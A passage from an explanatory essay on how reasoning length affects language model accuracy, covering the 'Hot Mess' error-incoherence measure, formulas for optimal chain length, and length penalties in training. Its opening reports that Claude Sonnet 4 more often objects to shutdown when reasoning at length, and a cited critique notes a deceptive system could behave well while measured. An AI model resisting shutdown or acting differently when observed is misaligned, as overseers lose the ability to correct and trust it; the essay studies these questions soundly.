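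A developer who tested Sonnet 4 only without reasoning would have underestimated how often it objects to shutdown when it reasons at length. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend running safety tests across the full range of reasoning lengths. To learn whether the stated reluctance affects what a model does, researchers would need a test in which the model can interfere with its own shutdown.

These results do little to decide between the transient and mismatch views. Better judgment doesn't imply one particular answer about shutdown, and a program can't check which answer is true. o3 and Sonnet 4 moved in opposite directions, which suggests that each company's training affects the result. A later Claude model could score 95% at every length because Anthropic had taught it a firmer standard reply, without reasoning any better.

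### Bias, variance and incoherence

A score of 47% also doesn't show how consistent the model is. Sonnet 4 might accept shutdown every time on 47% of the questions and never on the rest, or it might accept it about 47% of the time on each question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these cases, developed to study whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, as a "hot mess".

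They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, so it is large when the model keeps making the same mistake. Variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

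A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value near 1 means its errors are almost entirely inconsistent. For a set of questions, the researchers sum the variance and the error separately across the questions before dividing.

Their main results use a version of this measure based on logarithms, but they found similar patterns with a simpler one, the Brier score. If a model picks one option each time, the simpler version gives

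bias² = (1 − share right)² + sum of the squared shares of each wrong option

variance = 1 − sum of the squared shares of all options

The table applies these formulas to invented models that each answer one question ten times. The right answer is A.

| Invented figures | Answers (A, B, C, D) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1, 9, 0, 0 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
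| Newer model, short reasoning | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Newer model, long reasoning | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 72.5% |

The newer model is plainly better, with less than half the older model's error. Its incoherence is higher, at 60% compared with 10%, because the older model was almost always wrong in the same way.

When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, as in the first two rows, incoherence on that question equals the share of right answers. It therefore rises as the model improves, until the model makes no errors and the measure no longer applies. This also holds for each of the two-option shutdown questions. Sonnet 4's incoherence would be 47% if it accepted shutdown 47% of the time on every question, but zero if it always accepted on 47% of the questions and never on the others.

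### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on tasks that included science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and the safety questions. Each model's errors were more incoherent on questions where it reasoned longer on average, including questions about shutdown. When models answered freely instead of choosing from options, the wording of their answers also generally varied more on questions with longer reasoning.

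To control for difficulty, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. On the science questions, the longer answers were clearly more incoherent. So were the programming attempts with more actions, when the researchers split those by number of actions. Accuracy hardly differed between the halves.

The third row of the table shows one way this can happen. With long reasoning, six answers out of ten are still correct, but the wrong ones are spread over three options instead of one. Performance has not got worse by the definition used for inverse scaling. Long reasoning may even be more useful to someone who can ask several times, because scattered wrong answers rarely outvote the right one. If ties are broken at random, a vote among five answers would be right about 68% of the time with short reasoning and about 80% with long reasoning.

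Hägele and colleagues tested a similar remedy by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it can't always undo an action and try again. For example, averaging can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted by mistake.

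Assigning larger reasoning budgets had a different effect from natural variation in reasoning length. It improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct itself, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how their budgets work. Extra reasoning may also help a model consistently answer questions it previously got right only sometimes, but not those it always gets wrong, which would leave fewer but more consistent errors.

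As with the logic puzzles, assigned budgets are better evidence of what length causes, and by that measure longer reasoning does not generally make errors less consistent. A long answer is more likely a sign that the model is unsure. But accuracy is equal in the two halves, so confusion can't be affecting the results here exactly as it may have in the puzzles.

### Objections to the measure

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, offers a different explanation for the split within questions. A short chain of reasoning may be able to make only one or two options look plausible, while a long chain can do so for more of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than from a tendency of models to lose track. This explanation fits the results as well as the researchers' does. The correlation would still hold, so a long answer would still be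 a warning that another attempt might come out differently.

A longer critique, *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, mostly concerns model size and the conclusions about AI risk. Its author accepts that the researchers could fairly have reported a link between incoherence and task length. But a model with very small bias and slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent while almost never failing, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. The author sees little reason to infer from such a measure that a very capable system wouldn't pursue a harmful goal. A deceptive system could also behave well while being measured.

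The objection about tiny errors is correct, and the invented table shows a milder case of it. Incoherence describes what kind of errors a model makes, so it is misleading without the error rate. A commenter adds that the measure could count random play as a fault in games where it is the best strategy. Another calls the main finding obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for them to cause more consistent misbehavior. That complaint is fair for the comparison across questions, but not for the split within each question, where the task stays the same.

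One of the researchers replied that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, since they had studied only whether errors agree across repeated attempts. They revised the paper to use "error-incoherence" and toned down their summary. Another apologized for the hasty first version of the summary but defended the paper. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, and that error-incoherence has a very robust link with task length and a complex one with model size.

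### Model size and later models

The evidence on model size comes mainly from Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, incoherence fell with size, so the remaining errors were more often the same ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

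Results for other model families were less consistent. According to the longer critique, incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 fell with size in four of five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 showed no rise even on the hardest general knowledge questions. A separate experiment trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, as if they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Because the models were so small and the task so artificial, the experiment is weak evidence about systems thousands of times larger.

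Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove inconsistent errors, and that these errors will matter more as people give models longer tasks. The first claim seems reasonable for hard questions. But inconsistent errors can decrease even if their share of total error stays level or rises, as long as total error is falling, and variance did fall with model size, though slowly. Nothing here suggests that larger models lose more accuracy from longer reasoning than smaller ones.

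The measure could still help to explain the harms that Gema and colleagues found. On the mismatch view, these harms come from fixed habits, which should often produce the same mistake each time and so show up as bias. Opus 4's drift toward sleep and stress when predicting grades looks like such a mistake. If its wrong counts of fruit differed on every attempt, a general loss of reliability over long chains would be a better explanation. The test isn't decisive, because a habit of using every detail in the prompt could also lead to a different wrong number each time. But anyone with the original answers could calculate both parts of the error at each budget, and higher bias at longer budgets would support the mismatch view.

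Both studies used models from 2025. A developer could test whether Sonnet 4's shift on shutdown persists in its successors by asking them newly worded questions at several effort levels, without telling them to use up a reasoning budget, and repeating each question 30 times. The repeated answers would show whether a later model still changes its answer from one attempt to the next, which an average score can't reveal.

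## Why the best length of reasoning changes as models improve

Long chains of reasoning may go wrong simply because each step is another chance for error, but steps also divide a hard problem into easier ones. If both effects matter, accuracy should rise with length up to some point and then fall. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a formula in *When More is Less*. They conclude that the best length grows with the difficulty of the task and shrinks as the model becomes more capable, so a length that suited an older model could reduce its successor's accuracy.

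### A formula for the best length

Wu and colleagues start with long sums. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 contains six additions, which a model can do one at a time in six steps or three at a time in two. For a task with *T* operations divided evenly over *N* steps, they give the accuracy as

A(*N*) = α × [(1 − E)(1 − σ)]^*N*

Here α is a constant, σ is the chance that the model sets up a step wrongly, and E is the chance that it then gets the step's answer wrong. In the simplest version,

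E = *T* / (*N* × *M*) and σ = *T* / *C*

where *M* is the model's ability, measured as the number of operations it can handle in one step, and *C* is the difficulty of the hardest task its training prepared it for. Adding steps lowers E, because each step contains less work. It doesn't lower σ, and every step has to succeed, so accuracy eventually falls. The peak is at

*N*\* = (*T* / *M*) × *Z* / (*Z* + 1), with *Z* = W₋₁(−(1 − *T*/*C*) / e)

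where W₋₁ is one branch of the Lambert W function, which solves equations of the form *w*e^*w* = *x*. When σ is small, the best number of steps is close to √(*TC*/2) / *M*. Doubling the difficulty then raises it by about 40%, and doubling the ability halves it.

In the formula, one wrong step makes the answer wrong, so a model can't recover from an error. Wu and colleagues don't model checking and backtracking separately, although reasoning models do a lot of both. The formula also lets *M* grow while *C* stays fixed, which means a more capable model can do more in each step but sets steps up wrongly as often as before.

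### How improvement can create inverse scaling

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this implies for later models. Let *c* be the difficulty of the task relative to the model's ability (*T*/*M*), and *s* the chance of a slip at each step. Then

accuracy = [(1 − *c*/*N*)(1 − *s*)]^*N*

| Invented model | *c* | *s* | Best number of steps | Accuracy, 2 steps | Accuracy, 6 steps | Accuracy, 12 steps |
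|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 2% | 6 | 24.0% | 29.7% | 27.6% |
| Newer model, handles harder steps | 0.25 | 2% | 2 | 73.5% | 68.6% | 61.0% |
| Newer model, slips less | 1 | 0.5% | 11 | 24.8% | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Newer model, both improvements | 0.25 | 0.5% | 3 | 75.8% | 75.2% | 73.1% |

Suppose low effort means two steps and high effort means six. The older model scores 5.7 points higher at high effort than at low effort. The newer model, which handles harder steps, is far more accurate at both settings but scores 4.9 points lower at high effort than at low effort. Its improvement caused inverse scaling that the older model didn't have. This kind of improvement doesn't support the view that inverse scaling is transient, because the newer model also has to learn to stop sooner.

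A model that improves only by slipping less needs more steps than the older one. The best length in this example is roughly *c*/√(2*s*), so it stays the same if *c* halves while *s* falls to a quarter. With both improvements, going from two steps to six loses only 0.6 points, so the harm nearly disappears even if the model stops when it did before. Whether more capable models need shorter reasoning therefore depends on what they get better at.

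Reasoning models may already have a low effective slip rate because they catch some of their own mistakes. On Gema and colleagues' school arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high even over long chains of reasoning. If the models had slipped on 2% of steps and never recovered, accuracy would have visibly dropped. Either uncorrected slips were rarer than that, or most of the extra steps could go wrong without spoiling the answer.

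### Two other derivations

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, start from the number of possible answers. They argue that the error in choosing among *K* answers grows in proportion to *K*^(2/*d*), where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. If a model instead narrows the answer down in *n* equal steps, each step has only *K*^(1/*n*) options, and the errors add up to an amount proportional to

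*n* × *K*^(2/(*nd*))

The relative error is smallest when the number of steps is *n* = (2/*d*) ln *K*. For example, with 10,000 possible answers and *d* = 4, the error is 100 for a direct answer, 20 for two steps with 100 options each, 12.6 for four steps with 10 options each, and 14.2 for eight steps with about three options each. Splitting the choice reduces the error at first, but once each step has few options, further splitting increases it.

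The derivation assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the model can easily identify plausible next steps. Nadgir and colleagues say it suits logic, mathematics and programming and may not cover open-ended tasks. They also reject chain length as a measure of a problem's difficulty, because in their formula the gain from reasoning depends only on *K* and *d*.

They then varied the prompts given to Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 to get shorter and longer reasoning. Error was lowest at intermediate lengths on two sets of mathematics problems. They also divided AIME contest problems into four groups and chose the cutoffs that gave the clearest pattern, but even then the hardest group had no clear best length. They acknowledge that these experiments don't prove that a best length exists.

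Gan, Hao and Liu (2025), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, borrow from the theory of how models learn from data to treat reasoning as a search that moves toward a correct answer with a random disturbance at each step. They derive that this disturbance is inversely proportional to the length *L* of the chain. Their upper limit on the expected error has one part that shrinks like 1/*L* and another that grows like √(*L* log *L*). Short chains are too noisy to settle on the answer, while long ones fit the particular prompt too closely. The derivation assumes that thoughts are points in a continuous space with a smooth measure of distance from the answer, which nobody can compute for a real model.

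An upper bound on the error can have a minimum even if the error itself has none, which weakens both derivations. All three theories imply that more capable models need shorter chains, but each relies on an assumption about what capability is. Wu and colleagues hold the rate of wrongly set-up steps fixed. Nadgir and colleagues assume that better models capture more of the dimensions in *d*, and Gan and colleagues assume that they are more sensitive to the details of a prompt. The theories' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the claim depends mostly on the experiments.

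### Measuring the best length

Wu and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, answer each of 30 hard contest problems 60 times at varied lengths. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. For the smallest model, the best length had a correlation of 0.57 with difficulty across 100 questions. The largest model was up to 40 points more accurate at its best length than at its longest.

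That last figure is probably too high. Picking the best of several lengths after seeing the results favors lengths that did well by chance, as it does in studies that cut chains short, and the longest answers may come from confused attempts. Wu and colleagues avoided the second problem by training small models on their artificial sums. The models differed only in their number of layers, and were told how many additions to do in each step. Deeper models did best with fewer steps, while longer sums needed more and bigger steps. This is good evidence that the trade-off exists, but the task matches the formula's assumptions almost exactly.

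In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) asked which kind of difficulty calls for more reasoning. They used ten tasks, such as following a pointer around a list or tracking football players who swap positions, and described each as a machine that moves between states. For example, a machine that checks whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s needs two states (even and odd) and five moves, one for each digit. They generated new questions to vary the number of moves and the number of states separately.

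Accuracy peaked at some length of reasoning for every combination of model and task. Across eleven models, the best length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves but only 0.23 with the number of states. More reasoning seems to help when a task requires more steps in sequence, and much less when it has more possibilities to track. This fits the fruit questions, where distractors add material but no steps.

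Lee, Rush and Vafa also found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning had a longer best length than ordinary models, even though they were generally more accurate. This conflicts with a simple rule that more capable models need less reasoning. The finding fits the third row of the invented table if reasoning training mainly teaches models to catch slips. Within one family of models trained the same way, larger models could still have a shorter best length, as Wu and colleagues found.

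Lee, Rush and Vafa predicted the best length for new questions and discarded answers far from it, which raised R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0% and o3-mini's from 96.3% to 97.5%. But the models chose the lengths themselves, so confusion could explain both this gain and the peaks in accuracy. The description of the tasks doesn't explain why accuracy falls either, since a machine that has reached the right state could stay there indefinitely.

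### Learning to stop sooner

Reinforcement learning could teach a model its best length of reasoning without anyone specifying that length. Wu and colleagues model this as a choice among a few lengths, where length *N* earns a reward of 1 with probability A(*N*) and 0 otherwise. They prove that with small enough updates the model ends up always choosing the most accurate length.

They tested this on a small model that had learned to do sums with 24 additions at several lengths in equal proportion.

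| Steps used for 24 additions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 24 | 68% |

As the model was rewarded for correct answers, it increasingly used five steps. But five was both the best length and the shortest in the results, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned to use the best length or only to be brief. Testing it on sums for which the shortest length was not the best would have been more informative.

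The distinction matters because some training methods favor short answers whether or not they are more accurate. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that if a method divides the learning signal by the length of the answer, each token of a short correct answer is reinforced more strongly than each token of a long one. GRPO, a widely used method, does this in its original form. Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen model on programming problems and saw its answers get shorter, so part of that shortening may be unrelated to accuracy.

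Training can also lengthen reasoning. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose chains of thought grew steadily, while *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such training often makes answers much shorter, even without a penalty for length. Both results fit the theory, because a model may start below or above its best length, so neither supports it much. A proper test would measure the best length before training and check whether the model moves toward it.

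Gan and colleagues trained several models with reinforcement learning and recorded the length of reasoning at which each settled. Models reasoned longer when trained on harder mathematics, and larger models settled at shorter lengths than smaller ones in the same family. Five training algorithms led to similar lengths, which they take as evidence that the best length depends on the task and the model. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective* found that length also varied with the algorithm. On school arithmetic, the same small Qwen model settled at about 120 to 180 tokens with the paper's own method and typically used 200 to 500 with GRPO, and its accuracy was comparable or better at the shorter length. Training therefore does not always settle at the best length.

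Models may also keep reasoning after they could have stopped. *ExpThink* (2026) followed a model through about 55 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's average answer shortened from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct answer found so far for each problem fell from an average of 5,500 tokens to 1,000. This gap exaggerates the waste, because the shortest length found so far can only fall, and a few short answers are correct by luck. Still, rewarding correct answers put little pressure on the model to shorten its longer ones.

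### Penalties for length and what they cost

Developers can supply that reason by penalizing length, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 and Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applied a milder penalty, and only to easy problems. Among a model's correct answers to the same problem, those shorter than average received more reward and longer ones received less. The answers became much shorter at nearly the same accuracy, although the researchers had selected versions of the model that lost no more than one point on a validation set.

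A uniform penalty is riskier because a penalty that stops a model from overthinking easy questions can also make it give up too early on hard ones. Suppose each of the invented models loses 1% of the reward for a correct answer with every step. The older model then earns the most reward with four steps instead of six, and its accuracy falls by half a point. If the penalty is 5% per step, it earns the most with two steps, and its accuracy falls by 5.7 points. The newer model that handles harder steps moves to one step under either penalty and loses almost no accuracy.

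Real models need a minimum amount of reasoning on many problems. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 to reason in bullet points, without spaces, only in numbers, or in Chinese. Accuracy mostly tracked the length of the reasoning, and the style made little difference. On one question, prompts that led to more than a certain number of tokens produced the right answer and the others failed, with two exceptions. *ChainPrune* (2026) found that the shortest correct answers get longer as problems get harder, so a length limit that is more than enough for an easy problem can be too low for a hard one.

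An alternative is to let the model set its own reasoning length, as with adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 4.6. This works only if the model can tell how much reasoning a question needs. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, studied this in two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, taking ten answers to each mathematics question. Among the questions it always got right, each model wrote more on those that the other found harder. On the contest problems, one model's average length rose from 1,691 tokens to 2,833.

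The models adapted less well to questions beyond their ability. Both wrote less on contest problems that neither ever solved than on problems that the stronger model sometimes solved and the weaker never did. The weaker model averaged about 6,500 tokens on the first group and 7,400 on the second. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, although stopping early is sensible if more reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. They also capped answers at 8,000 tokens, which compresses differences among the longest ones. Both models are very small, and larger ones may judge difficulty better.

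A model's training also affects whether it reasons at the length that suits it. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues criticize training different models on the same examples of reasoning. On their synthetic arithmetic problems, a six-layer model trained on solutions of the best length for it outperformed a nine-layer model trained on solutions of mixed lengths. A model distilled from the reasoning of a much larger one may therefore learn steps that are too big for it, and would need its own reinforcement learning to correct this.

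### From checkable answers to judgment

Wu and colleagues' proof requires a reward that is higher when the answer is right. Training can't find the most accurate length this way for a judgment task without an accepted answer, so the model would have to apply what it learned from mathematics and code about when to stop reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained models on sums and programming problems, and Gan and colleagues trained them on mathematics, so neither set of experiments establishes that this learning carries over to judgment tasks.

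Whether training to stop sooner carries over to other tasks probably depends on what the model learns. A model that learns to stop once further steps no longer change the answer could do better on almost any question, but one that learns to recognize easy mathematics problems may still reason at length about a student's sleep and stress. GPT-5's training to admit failure carried over only weakly to AbstentionBench, but stopping sooner may generalize more easily than declining to answer.

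The theories also describe a different kind of error from the one in the grades task. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a model reasons correctly until it makes a mistake. Claude Opus 4's drift away from study hours looks more like a consistent preference for other features. Stopping sooner would have limited the error, but it wouldn't have taught the model which features matter.

Developers can apply a length penalty to judgment tasks more directly, since counting tokens doesn't require knowing the right answer. Su and colleagues trained one of their models to prefer its shorter answers, whether or not they were correct. Most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, which were longer to begin with, but correct answers also became 10% to 25% shorter, and accuracy on mathematics stayed fairly high. A developer could do the same with questions about relevance or evidence, but without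 correct answers to compare against, they couldn't tell whether the model had stopped overthinking or started leaving out considerations it needed.

The grades task could test transfer because its answers are known, even though weighing the features takes judgment. A researcher would train two copies of a model on mathematics, penalizing length in only one, and then ask both to predict new students' grades without examples. If the penalized copy reasoned more briefly and made smaller errors, then what it learned about when to stop would have transferred. The researcher could then make both copies reason for the same length. If their errors grew by the same amount, the penalty would have changed only when the model stops, without improving its judgment over long chains of reasoning.
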